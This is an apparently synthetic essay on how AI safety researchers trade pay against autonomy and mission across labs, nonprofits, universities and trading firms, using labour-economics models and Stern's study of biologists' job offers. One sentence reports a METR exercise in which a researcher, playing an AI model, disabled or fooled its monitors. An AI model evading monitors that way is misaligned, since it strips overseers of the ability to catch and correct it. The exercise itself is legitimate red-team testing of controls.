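# Pay, mission and where AI safety researchers choose to work

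## Who employs these researchers, and on what terms

Technical AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they don't. People who can do this research know how to train large models and run experiments on them. They could use the same skills to build more powerful AI systems or predict prices on financial markets, often for more pay. Economists since Adam Smith have asked how workers weigh pay against a job's other qualities. Here the question is how much pay scientists will give up for research freedom and a purpose they believe in.

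Suppose a researcher finishing a doctorate in machine learning has four job offers. Two are from the same frontier lab, a company that trains the most advanced AI models. One of its offers is from a capabilities team, which works to make the models more powerful, and the other is from an alignment team, which studies how to make them behave as intended. The third offer is from a nonprofit that tests other companies' models, and the fourth is from a trading firm. The nonprofit pays least. If she goes there anyway, the pay she turned down isn't a reliable measure of how much she values safety work. Her choice could also have depended on which models she can use, what she may publish, who picks her problems, and whether she will own shares in a company whose products she has to judge.

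In the following sections, a safety-relevant researcher is someone whose skills would let them do technical research on AI safety, whether or not they do it now. The field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that it had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The post counted estimated staff at known organisations, so it misses people who do such work elsewhere and leaves out those who could do it but do something else.

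### Five kinds of employer

Safety researchers at frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have stronger models, more computing power, more information and stronger collaborators than those outside, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. It adds that those who write release policies work beside the people who will apply them. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, write that lab researchers use models months ahead of anything public, and that at OpenAI the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. In exchange, the lab controls what its researchers can publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because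 some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

Nonprofit research groups and evaluators offer independence from the companies whose systems they study. METR, an evaluator that measures what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them, is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. The work can be hands-on. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a researcher played the part of an AI model and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the monitors meant to catch it. Some nonprofits build their own AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded LawZero in Montreal to develop AI that is safe by design. In an open letter in the newsletter *Transformer*, Bengio (2026) reports that Canada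 and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

Universities give researchers the widest choice of problems and the clearest right to publish, but researchers there usually have less computing power and work with models that are also available to the public. Chandar and Frazier, of Stanford and the University of Texas, describe friends and colleagues leaving both universities for industry.

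Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, employ both technical and policy researchers. They have no product to sell, and their staff work close to the officials who make the rules. The institutes cannot match AI companies' pay, and 80,000 Hours considers this a handicap in recruiting.

Quantitative trading firms, which use statistical models to buy and sell securities, offer technically similar research with a different aim. In its job advertisement *AI Researcher* (2026), Hudson River Trading describes training "foundation models for markets" on vast amounts of market data, and says that its AI team's models drive a significant share of its trading. A researcher there would see her work used, but probably not published in a journal. Advisor Perspectives (2025) quotes a complaint that the firms are growing more secretive,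 and reports that their non-compete agreements have hurt their recruiting.

These employers recruit from overlapping pools of people. eFinancialCareers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have openly tried to recruit young staff from trading firms. The trading firm Optiver has opened its own AI lab in Shanghai. Trading firms also try to recruit from AI companies. In May 2025, the head of AI at Hudson River Trading asked researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic in a public post whether they were tired of overhiring and muddled organisation charts.

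### Access against independence

Researchers can get access to a lab's unreleased systems without joining it. METR, for example, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team broader access, which Anthropic calls employee-like. Syzov (2026) describes the terms in an article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data or details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

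An early product of this access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

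Researchers who work for an evaluator may not be free to publish, even if the evaluator is fully independent. METR imposes secrecy on its own staff. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how it sorts information into six levels. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it by codename.

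Independence also makes it harder for the nonprofit METR to recruit. Anthropic holds that an independent evaluator should own no equity in the company it evaluates. METR goes further and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. It was once less strict. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was open to such donations within limits, for example if they made up less than half of its funding. She also explained that judging the labs' safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work at the labs, so METR has to compete with them directly for staff, and that fundraising limits how well it can do so. Refusing lab employees' donations protects METR's credibility but removes one source of money for salaries. METR still accepts donations from people in finance, including individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

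### Pay, autonomy and mission

Total compensation means salary, bonus and the yearly value of shares. Economists often use "wage" in a similarly broad sense, to cover benefits as well as cash, according to eCampusOntario's *Labour Market Equilibrium and Wage Determinants*. Labs pay partly in shares, which a nonprofit cannot offer, so comparing salaries alone would understate what the researcher with four offers gives up by choosing the nonprofit.

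Shares also make it more expensive to leave a lab. Unvested equity is shares that an employer has promised but that an employee forfeits if she leaves before a set date. A researcher who leaves after two years gives up shares she may already think of as hers, while one who turns down the lab at the outset gives up an offer. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay at labs longer than they think they should because of these "golden handcuffs". It adds that an employer that prizes independence may hesitate to hire a candidate who still has a financial stake in a lab.

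Autonomy is control over which questions one works on and how. Mission is the purpose beyond profit that an employer says it serves, and that its staff may share. A job can easily offer one without the other, though people often confuse the two, perhaps because a well-funded safety nonprofit can offer both. A trading firm whose only aim is profit might let a gifted researcher follow her own ideas for years, while an alignment team whose purpose she cares about deeply might assign her a problem that somebody else chose.

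The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's change of job shows why the distinction is useful. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) looks back on about seven years at a grantmaking organisation that gave him time to work out his own views on AI and room for independent writing. He calls it a better version of the philosophical career he had once hoped for. He left for a more definite task, helping to design the character and guiding principles of Anthropic's model Claude. He does not say he expects less freedom, and one move is weak evidence about anyone else. Still, both employers offered him a mission, and he already had a great deal of autonomy. Influence over a widely used model was one thing the first job could not give him, and a survey with a single question about "meaningful work" would not capture that difference.

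The research often refers to a taste for science and to mission drift. A taste for science is a researcher's wish to choose problems, publish and win recognition from peers. It overlaps with autonomy, but a researcher who fully controls her agenda and has no right to publish would have only part of what she wants. Mission drift is a change in what an employer does that staff see as a departure from the purpose they joined for. It can happen without any change in their autonomy.

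### What a difference in pay measures

A compensating differential is the pay gap that the market sets between two jobs that are equal except that one is more pleasant or worthwhile. The economist Sherwin Rosen, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Do more capable workers get better working conditions?* (2012), defined these differentials as those needed to "equalize the total monetary and nonmonetary advantages or disadvantages" of different kinds of work. Economists estimate them partly to learn the value of things that nobody sells separately, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, and freedom to choose a research problem is one of those things.

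A person's willingness to pay is the most pay they would give up to have a given feature in a job. It can differ widely from the market's differential, although the two are easily confused. In an invented example, five equally able researchers could each earn $500,000 a year on a capabilities team. To work on alignment instead, the first would give up at most $250,000 a year, the second $120,000, the third $50,000, the fourth $30,000 and the fifth nothing. Their average willingness to pay is $90,000.

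An employer that has two alignment posts and must pay both holders the same can fill them by offering $380,000. The second researcher is the marginal worker, the last person the employer must attract to fill its posts, and the pay gap of $120,000 reflects her preferences alone. The first researcher would have come for $250,000, so she receives a surplus of $130,000, which economists call a rent. If the employer opens two more posts, it must raise pay to $470,000 to attract the fourth researcher, and the gap shrinks to $30,000 even though nobody's preferences have changed. How steeply pay must rise as a team grows depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage rise in the number of willing workers when pay rises by one percent.

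In this example the gap is first larger and then smaller than the average willingness to pay. The market differential may be very different from what workers would pay on average, according to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The pay gap between safety jobs and other jobs could therefore be small even if a few researchers would accept enormous cuts, and large even if most people in the field would accept none.

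The example also involves selection, the effect of a job's terms on which kinds of people apply, accept and stay. The two researchers in the first alignment posts care most about alignment, so an interviewer who asked only them would get an average of $185,000, about twice the figure for all five. Rosen's *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets* makes such sorting central to the theory, treating pay differences as the result of assigning workers to jobs partly by taste.

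Researchers also differ in ability. Healthcare Economist observes that more capable workers typically have both higher pay and better conditions. A raw comparison of pay can therefore suggest that researchers give up no pay for freedom, or even that they earn more with it. The next section covers the formal models that address this problem.

### Choosing an employer and choosing a team

For the researcher with four offers, the lab and the nonprofit differ in almost every respect, including shares, model access, freedom to publish, independence and colleagues. The lab's two teams have the same employer, the same kind of shares and the same official mission, so a pay gap between them would come much closer to measuring how the research topic itself affects pay.

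Most of the available evidence is about the choice of employer, comparing universities with companies or nonprofits with firms, so it supports conclusions about a lab's alignment team only indirectly. For instance, a lab could not use a finding that scientists accept lower pay at universities to work out how much less it could pay its alignment staff than its capabilities staff. The two groups might have identical contracts because the company uses one pay scale.

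Not everyone who chooses a company also chooses a team. *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, a guide from an interview-coaching site that draws on conversations with engineers in 2026, says that Anthropic tests software engineers' agreement with its mission from the first call but matches them to teams after the main round of interviews. Some research job postings name the team from the start, such as Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. Even then, the applicant may end up elsewhere. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that people who applied for risk-reducing roles try for other ones.

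Some people who train in AI safety go on to work on AI capabilities. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a 2024 survey of people who had been through a training programme for AI safety researchers, three respondents from the earlier cohorts classed their current work as capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data, and one of those two described the job as both alignment and pretraining. This is a very small group, and the survey does not show what they would have earned elsewhere. The two at Anthropic may well have shared the company's mission, since someone who believes that a careful lab at the frontier makes the world safer can see building its models as part of that mission.

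People disagree about whether such a move is a loss to safety. 80,000 Hours thinks that depends largely on the role. It holds that some jobs reduce risk even at a company that is making things more dangerous overall, but that the great majority of jobs at frontier labs mainly speed up AI development. Bengio is more concerned with the employer. He grants that lab staff have far more information and resources than the public, but he argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and he urges people who put safety first to leave. A researcher who agrees with him would view the lab's two offers alike, so the pay difference that matters is between the lab and the nonprofit. For one who agrees with 80,000 Hours, the pay difference between the lab's two teams also matters, and there is less evidence about that difference than about the other.

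## Models of the trade between pay, autonomy and mission

Economists have built several models of workers who accept lower pay for something else they value. The models differ in what else workers value and in how much employers know about applicants, and both affect how much pay an AI safety employer should offer.

### Rosen's equalising differences

The standard model comes from *The theory of equalizing differences* (Rosen, 1987), and *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015) goes through a simple version. A worker who takes a job both sells her labour and buys the job's attributes, so her wage combines two prices. Rosen's example compares clean and dirty jobs, but alignment and capabilities posts can take their place.

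Each researcher has her own Z, the extra pay that would make a capabilities post exactly as attractive to her as an alignment post. She chooses capabilities work if the pay gap between the two is larger than Z, and alignment work if it is smaller.

Each employer also has a figure, B, which is the output per worker it loses by offering the more attractive kind of job. For a lab, B might be the revenue it gives up when a researcher studies how to oversee models instead of how to make them more powerful. A lab does better to offer capabilities jobs and pay the premium if its B is larger than the pay gap, and to offer alignment jobs if its B is smaller.

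The pay gap, Δw, settles at the level where the number of people who want each kind of post equals the number of posts of that kind. Rosen's condition is G(Δw) = 1 − F(Δw), where G(Δw) is the share of workers whose Z is below the gap and F(Δw) is the share of employers whose B is below it.

The gap equals the Z of the marginal worker only, as in the earlier example of five researchers. The rest of the alignment team have a higher Z and would stay if the gap widened a little, so their attachment to alignment could double without changing anyone's pay. A change on the employers' side does move the gap. If training larger models becomes more profitable, B rises, labs want more capabilities staff, and the gap has to widen until enough people switch.

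If everyone had the same Z, the gap would equal Z. Tastes seem to vary, though. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) find that workers agree on which firms pay the most but disagree on which they would prefer to work for.

Rosen also assumes that workers and employers have perfect information, and the simple version of the model lets workers take whichever job they prefer. Williams describes a famous case in which they could not. In a 1945 study, Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets asked why American physicians earned about 32% more than dentists. Four times as many people applied to medical schools as to dental schools, so the extra pay evidently more than made up for medicine's drawbacks. Friedman and Kuznets concluded that the gap came mainly from the American Medical Association's limits on the number of doctors. Places at frontier labs may be scarce too, and some people at safety nonprofits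 may have given up no pay, because no lab made them an offer.

Differences in ability also make it hard to measure how much pay people give up for better jobs. People who can earn more "spend" some of their earning power on better jobs, according to a passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Labor Economics* (2012). Suppose a gifted researcher turns down $900,000 at a trading firm for a $600,000 job in which she chooses her own problems. A less gifted colleague takes the best trading job he can get, at $500,000. Comparing their salaries would suggest that freedom raises pay by $100,000, even though she gave up $300,000 for it. Williams cites a 1980 review of studies that compared different workers. It found some clear support for Rosen's theory but "an uncomfortable number of exceptions", which researchers most often blamed on unmeasured ability. Comparing several offers made to the same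 person avoids this problem, and the economist Scott Stern later did this for biologists.

### What it costs to hire more people

The marginal worker matters a great deal to an employer that pays all its researchers the same. In an invented group of 1,000 equally able researchers, each has an outside offer of $600,000 a year. To work at a safety nonprofit, 50 would give up 60% of that, 100 would give up 40%, 250 would give up 20% and the other 600 would give up nothing.

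| Researchers hired | Pay for each | Total cost per year | Extra cost per added person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $240,000 | $12 million | |
| 150 | $360,000 | $54 million | $420,000 |
| 400 | $480,000 | $192 million | $552,000 |
| 1,000 | $600,000 | $600 million | $680,000 |

When the nonprofit grows from 50 people to 150, each newcomer earns $360,000 but adds $420,000 to the budget. The other $60,000 goes to raises for the original 50, who were willing to work for less. The last 600 people each add $680,000 to the budget, which is more than they could earn elsewhere. Something similar can happen when funders put more money into a field with few researchers.

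The average researcher in this group would give up $72,000, or 12% of the outside offer. A nonprofit that judged the field by its first 50 staff, who gave up 60%, would greatly overestimate the pay cut the next hundred people it tried to hire would accept.

With 400 staff, the nonprofit could save $24 million a year by paying each person the least she would accept. But it would have to know how much each applicant cares about the mission, and applicants who expected this to lower their pay would have good reason to hide it.

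### Lower pay in exchange for control

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) applies the idea of a pay discount to autonomy. It defines a university as an employer that commits to letting scientists choose their own projects and methods. A firm cannot make that commitment, because once the scientists join, its owner will direct them to whatever work is most profitable.

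In the model, a project is worth nothing until it has passed through several stages. A scientist who joins at one of these stages studies the idea so far, and only then learns which of two strategies she would enjoy more. The practical strategy moves the project to the next stage with probability p, and the alternative strategy never does. She prefers the practical strategy with probability α. Having to follow the strategy she likes less is as bad for her as losing a sum of money z.

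A university can hire her for R, the pay she could get in another profession, because she always does what she prefers there. A firm always insists on the practical strategy, so it has to pay R + (1 − α)z.

At the last stage, where success has probability p and is worth V, the firm's expected payoff is pV minus its higher wage. The university's is only αpV minus R, where R is its wage and α is the probability that a scientist chooses to work on the project. The firm does better if pV > z, where z is the scientist's loss from being directed to work she would not have chosen. This condition doesn't depend on α because the power to direct a scientist affects both the project and her welfare only when she would rather do something else.

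Aghion and colleagues give an example in which academic scientists cost $100,000 a year and private-sector scientists cost $200,000. If scientists prefer the practical strategy half the time, this gap implies that z is $200,000. A firm's control would then be worth paying for only if a scientist's practical work had an expected value above $200,000.

That is a low bar near the end of a project but can be a high one at the start. In another of their examples, a drug will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. If the last nine have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, success at the first stage is worth about $10 million. With z at $200,000, the first stage would belong in a university if its own chance of success were below roughly 2%. Aghion and colleagues prove that within a single line of research it is never best to put a university stage after a private one.

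Much alignment research resembles early-stage research, since it may take years to learn whether a method works on much stronger models. A lab may also gain little from work that benefits everyone. Aghion and colleagues deliberately leave such spillovers out of their model to show that there is a case for universities even without them.

The model depends on scientists having similar tastes. If their preferences were independent of one another, a university could hire many scientists and rely on a predictable share of them to choose the practical strategy. The model also assumes that a firm's promises of freedom are worthless. A lab might give its alignment team independence for years, but it could still reassign the team's researchers, and those who value autonomy would want extra pay for that risk.

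Aghion and colleagues add that the observed pay discounts may understate the true ones. Stern's estimate of 20–30% comes from people who had both academic and private offers, and so were "on the cusp" between the two. Others might refuse a private job at any salary, but they don't appear in the data.

### Matching workers to missions

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2004) models the value of a shared mission rather than control over one's work. A worker's effort, e, is the probability that her project succeeds, and its cost to her in money terms is e²/2. The employer can't observe her effort, so it pays a low basic wage plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. A worker who shares the mission also gets satisfaction from success, equivalent to a sum of money, m. She chooses the effort e = b + m, so a dollar of bonus and a dollar's worth of this satisfaction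 motivate her equally.

If a researcher has good offers elsewhere, the employer can pay the bonus that a profit-seeking firm would have to pay, minus m, the value she places on success. Suppose that a trading firm would offer her a $600,000 bonus for a successful project, and that she values success at a safety nonprofit at $200,000. The nonprofit can then offer $400,000 and get the same effort as the trading firm would.

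When outside offers are poor, the nonprofit does not have to match them. If it values success more than the worker does, it sets her bonus at half the difference. A worker who shares the mission then costs less and works harder. AI researchers have plenty of offers, so the trading firm example fits them better.

Besley and Ghatak show that the only stable arrangement matches workers with employers who share their mission, because these pairs create more value to divide. The pay discount a worker will accept therefore depends on the employer's particular mission. One researcher might believe that careful companies should build the most advanced AI, and another that outsiders should hold those companies to account. Both could care equally about safety, but an independent evaluator would get a large discount only from the one who believes in outside scrutiny.

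In this model, if the nonprofit changes its mission and the researcher's m falls from $200,000 to $50,000, it has to raise her bonus by $150,000 to keep her. Besley and Ghatak suggest that nonprofit status and a board of trustees can reassure staff that the mission is safe. They also warn that when donors give on condition that an organisation changes its mission, the change could demotivate staff. In the published version (2005), they note that the fit between staff and mission can also entrench bureaucratic conservatism.

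These models assume that earning more elsewhere and donating the money is a poor substitute for doing the work, either because donors can't fully control how others use their gifts or because people want to take part themselves. Some people in finance evidently find donating good enough, including those at Jane Street who give to METR. For a researcher who felt the same way, m would be small even if she cared a great deal about safety.

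### Low pay as a screen

In Besley and Ghatak's model, employers can see who shares their mission. When they can't, offering low pay might help them select for it. *The Wage Differential between Nonprofit Institutions and Corporations* (Handy and Katz, 1998) considers an employer that can test applicants' ability but not their motivation. By committing to a low wage, the employer can be sure that anyone who applies is motivated, and it can then choose the most able of them. In the example of the thousand researchers, an offer of $240,000 would attract only the 50 most committed.

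Delfgaauw and Dur (2002), in *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation*, object that offering a wage that appeals only to the most motivated works only if the supply of applicants is endless. In their model, each suitable person has only some chance of seeing the advertisement, so such a wage may leave the post empty. As an invented example, suppose that three highly committed people and ten moderately committed ones each have a 20% chance of seeing it. A low wage that only the three would accept fills the post 49% of the time. A higher wage that all thirteen would accept fills it 95% of the time. But if the employer can't tell the applicants apart and picks one at random, the higher wage leads to hiring a highly committed person only 22% of the time.

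Which wage is better depends on how hiring a moderately committed researcher compares with leaving the post empty. For most research posts, hiring her is probably much better, but a nonprofit whose staff will handle a lab's secrets or judge its safety claims might prefer to wait for someone more committed.

Delfgaauw and Dur find that if applicants can prove their commitment, an employer can offer higher pay without the risk of picking the wrong person, because it hires the most motivated applicant. The proof has to be credible, because otherwise everyone would claim to be as motivated as possible. Years of published safety work are harder to fake than interview answers about the mission, which an applicant can rehearse.

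They also find that an employer can exploit commitment too much. Applying takes time and effort, so nobody will apply if they expect an offer that only just beats their alternatives. The employer has to promise a minimum wage that leaves applicants better off, even if it can see exactly how motivated each of them is.

Low pay can also screen out more able researchers. Imagine two researchers who would each give up as much as 40% of their outside pay to work on safety. The first has an outside offer of $600,000. The second is more able and has one of $1 million. A nonprofit that pays $400,000 can hire the first, who needs $360,000, but not the second, who needs $600,000. A better test of ability would not help, because the second researcher would not apply.

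Data on American nonprofits suggest that this may happen in practice. *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* (2020) uses tax records to follow workers who change employers. The average nonprofit worker earns 5.5% less than the average worker at a for-profit firm, but 80% of that difference is due to who works at nonprofits. The remaining 20%, about 1.1 percentage points, is a penalty for working at a nonprofit. Nonprofits therefore tend to employ people who would earn less anywhere, though someone with low earning power may still be excellent at a nonprofit's work.

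Whether higher pay lowers commitment also depends on how commitment correlates with ability. If the two are unrelated, a higher salary attracts people who are abler but less committed on average. If the ablest researchers also tend to be the most committed, a higher salary could raise both ability and commitment.

Low pay is most useful as a screen when there are many qualified applicants and no other way to judge their motives. Technical AI safety is a small field, and many applicants have a record that shows what they care about. A safety nonprofit with little money may have to pay low salaries, but under these models it has little reason to use low pay as a test of commitment.

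### How pay can weaken other motives

The screening models are about who applies. Pay might also change the motives of people who already have the job, and teaching notes in MIT's *Why incentives can backfire* (2017) treat this as a separate theory. The best-known version is Bénabou and Tirole's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003). In their model, an employer knows something about a task that the worker does not, such as how unpleasant it is. The worker knows that the employer is better informed, so she treats the size of the reward as a clue. A large bonus suggests that the employer didn't expect her to want to do the task without it.

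In an invented example, a researcher has a 50% chance of succeeding at a project, and success would be worth $200,000 to her personally, so her expected benefit is $100,000. She thinks the work will be as unpleasant as losing $80,000, so she would do it without a bonus. Her manager then offers her $40,000 if the project succeeds. The offer raises her expected benefit to $120,000, but it also makes her suspect that the work is worse than she thought, and she now puts the unpleasantness at $110,000. She still does the work. If the manager withdraws the bonus the following year, her expected benefit falls back to $100,000, which is less than $110,000, so she stops doing work that she would have done without a bonus before the offer.

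Bénabou and Tirole prove that, in their model, larger bonuses raise effort while they last. The damage comes later, or on similar tasks without a bonus, and only if the employer knows more than the worker and is more inclined to offer rewards when the task is unattractive or the worker less able. If employers offered bonuses mainly for the most promising work, a bonus would be good news and would strengthen the worker's own motivation.

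An experienced alignment researcher probably knows as well as her manager what the work is like, so she would learn little from being offered a bonus. A graduate in her first job could infer more. The discouraging message comes from rewards that depend on performance. Bénabou and Tirole show that an employer can use a generous fixed salary to signal confidence in someone's ability, so a high base salary need not discourage safety researchers the way a large bonus might.

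In the model, employers offer the largest rewards where they expect the least enthusiasm. Someone studying workplace data might therefore find that well-rewarded teams work less hard and wrongly conclude that the rewards reduced their effort.

Bénabou and Tirole's later model, summarised in AcaWiki's *Incentives and prosocial behavior*, assumes that people also care about their reputation, both with others and in their own eyes. A researcher who takes a badly paid safety job shows her friends, and perhaps herself, that she means what she says about the risks. If the same job pays as well as a trading firm, taking it no longer shows this. Raising pay could then make the job less attractive to people who wanted it partly to prove their sincerity. How often pay drives out other motives is a question for experiments.

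### A fixed share or a fixed sum

Suppose competition for AI talent doubles every outside offer in the example of the thousand researchers, from $600,000 to $1.2 million. A researcher willing to give up 40% would have accepted $360,000 before, a sacrifice of $240,000. She now needs $720,000 if she will give up a fixed share of her pay, or $960,000 if she will give up a fixed sum.

The nonprofit used to spend $54 million a year on 150 researchers. Keeping all of them would now cost $108 million if their sacrifices are fixed shares and $144 million if they are fixed sums. If its budget stayed at $54 million, it could employ 75 researchers in the first case and 56 in the second.

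These models can't settle whether richer workers give up more pay for autonomy or mission, because each assumes an answer. Aghion and colleagues treat the value of control as a fixed sum, z, and Besley and Ghatak do the same for the value of a mission. Both assume that an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich worker as to a poor one, which keeps the algebra simple. Delfgaauw and Dur assume, more realistically, that an extra dollar matters less as income rises, so a richer worker will give up more dollars for the same satisfaction.

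How much more pay she gives up as outside offers rise depends on how quickly extra money loses value to her as her pay grows. If every doubling of pay adds the same amount of satisfaction, she gives up a fixed share of the outside offer. If extra money loses value faster, she gives up a growing share. Under one common formula, in which satisfaction from pay is minus one divided by pay, the researcher who once accepted $360,000 would need only about $514,000 after outside offers had doubled.

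There is some evidence against a fixed sum. DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2015) find that in California the pay gap between nonprofits and for-profit firms grows with workers' skill level. But they compare different kinds of workers, which doesn't show what one researcher would do if her outside offers doubled. The best evidence would come from similar people choosing between the same kinds of job at very different levels of outside pay.

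The answer also affects how to read a shrinking discount. If sacrifices are fixed sums, the researcher's 40% discount falls to 20% when outside pay doubles, even though she cares about safety as much as before. Someone who looked only at percentages might think researchers in the field had become less committed to safety.

Whether people give up a fixed share of their pay or a fixed sum matters even more for anyone who applies findings from lower-paid sciences to AI. A biologist who turns down $80,000 for a job that pays $60,000 gives up a quarter of her pay. An AI researcher with an offer of $600,000 would give up $150,000 if the share is fixed, and $20,000, or about 3%, if the sum is fixed.

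## Job offers and pay records, from biology to finance

The best-known estimate of how much pay scientists give up for research freedom is based on biologists' job offers in the late 1990s. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999), a working paper published in a journal in 2004, the economist Scott Stern compared the offers that each biologist received in a single search. Employers that allowed publishing offered about a quarter less than the same person could get from employers that did not.

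### Several offers to one person

Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who wanted a permanent research post and were open to working outside universities. He left out people who had only one offer, as well as offers for jobs outside research, which left 166 offers to 66 people. The offers came from established companies, start-ups, medical centres, universities and government laboratories. Some people skipped the questions about pay, so his salary analysis uses 123 offers, which averaged about $62,000.

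Across different people, offers that allowed publishing paid only about 3% more, with a margin of error many times larger. Among offers to the same person, those that allowed publishing paid about 24% less (0.27 lower on a logarithmic scale).

The two results differ because able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Ability varied widely, even though everyone in the sample had a doctorate. For comparable jobs, offers to a biologist at the 25th percentile of ability were nearly 40% below the median biologist's, and offers to one at the 75th percentile were nearly 40% above. The biologists employers valued most were also somewhat more likely to accept a job that allowed publishing.

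### Preference and productivity

In Stern's model, firms have two reasons to let scientists publish. Scientists enjoy taking part in open science and will accept less pay for it, which he calls the preference effect. Scientists who publish also hear about discoveries earlier and judge them better, so the firm gets more out of its research. This second effect, which he calls the productivity effect, can raise pay because scientists may be able to bargain for part of the gain. Permission to publish changes the pay of a scientist of ability γ by γ(φβ − α), where α is the strength of her taste for science, β is the gain in productivity and φ is the share of that gain she can claim.

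Suppose a biologist values publishing at $25,000 a year, and publishing makes her worth $20,000 a year more to the firm, half of which she can claim in pay. Her pay falls by $15,000, which is the $25,000 minus her $10,000 share. An economist who compared her offers would measure a $15,000 discount, although she would have given up as much as $25,000. The firm gains $35,000, before the cost of running a more open laboratory.

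The one-quarter discount is therefore a net figure, and biologists may value open science at more than that. The same could be true at an AI lab if publishing safety work helps it recruit or gain credibility.

Both effects grow with ability in the model, so firms that expect to hire the best scientists are the most likely to allow publishing. Stern argues that this complicates earlier findings that drug companies with open research cultures were more productive. If such a company pays 20% less and salaries are two thirds of its research budget, it can employ nearly 15% more scientists of the same ability. Some of its apparent productivity would come from lower pay rather than better ideas.

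### Publishing or choosing one's own problems

In the survey, jobs that let biologists continue their current research paid about 22% less than other offers to the same person. Jobs with stronger encouragement to publish also paid less, by about 7% for each extra point on a five-point scale. When Stern analyzed these features together, the discount for continuing one's research was still about 16%, but the discount for permission to publish shrank to about 6% and was no longer statistically significant.

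That analysis can't separate permission to publish from encouragement to publish, because the two tend to go together. But it suggests that autonomy explained at least as much of the lower pay as publication did. A lab that lets its alignment team choose its own questions but restricts what the team can publish might therefore still get much of the pay discount.

Job offers rated one point higher for access to the latest equipment paid about 10% more, although this link disappeared when Stern excluded academic offers. Access to computing power may also go with higher pay in AI, because employers that can afford a lot of it can usually afford high salaries too.

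### How much weight the biologists can bear

The estimate for publishing depends on so few offers that a few unusual ones could change it considerably. Stern knew the publication policy for 116 offers, and 91% of them allowed publishing, so only about ten did not. Each of those is informative only if the person who received it also had an offer that allowed publishing.

The discount also shrinks under stricter comparisons. It falls to about 16% after adjusting for the type of employer, promotion prospects, bonuses and stock options. It is about 13%, and only marginally significant, among the 84 offers left after excluding postdoctoral posts and offers from universities and medical centres. Within the margin of error, the discount for those offers could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter.

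The 13% estimate is more relevant to an AI lab because it compares jobs outside academia. The larger figure partly reflects differences between universities and companies other than publishing, such as job security, teaching and colleagues.

Comparing offers to one person removes differences in ability only if all employers value the same abilities. Boudou points out that academia rewards independent inquiry and theoretical depth, while companies put more weight on deadlines and commercially useful results. Suppose a company with strict deadlines offers a gifted theorist $60,000 and a company that publishes a lot offers her $70,000. The second company may have more use for her skills, and its higher offer would hide any discount for publishing. For someone better at meeting deadlines than at theory, the same problem would exaggerate the discount.

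Stern's method also assumes that all the offers were equally serious and that other features of the jobs did not differ systematically. Asking scientists what they would give up avoids some of these problems, but their answers are hypothetical.

### Whole careers and other professions

Starting salaries are a poor guide to pay ten or twenty years later. In *What's Another Year?*, Cheng (2021) followed the careers of 156,089 American research doctorate holders through academic posts, companies, nonprofits and government. Longer doctorates and postdoctoral posts let scientists stay in demanding academic research but significantly reduce their lifetime earnings. Some may accept lower earnings because they want to do the research, and others because they hope for a professorship that they never get.

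Other records also show higher lifetime earnings in industry than in academia. *Industry or Academia, Basic or Applied?* (Agarwal and Ohyama, 2013) explains scientists' careers through differences in ability and preferences. In this model, universities and companies also differ in how much they invest in equipment and in how much basic and applied scientists help one another. The gap in lifetime earnings therefore reflects both the pay scientists choose to give up and how much each kind of employer could gain from their work.

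Public-interest lawyers are another natural test, since they could often work for corporate firms. Measuring how much pay they give up requires estimating what those firms would have offered them. If they earn $50,000 and corporate lawyers earn $100,000, they seem to give up half their pay, but they give up only about 17% if corporate firms would have offered these particular lawyers $60,000. Stern mentions a 1983 study of lawyers by Burton Weisbrod as a rare attempt to measure how professional ethics affect pay, and calls it interesting but not conclusive. He suggests comparing several offers to each law student, as he did for biologists, because law schools would provide much larger samples.

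### Lower pay in cleaner industries

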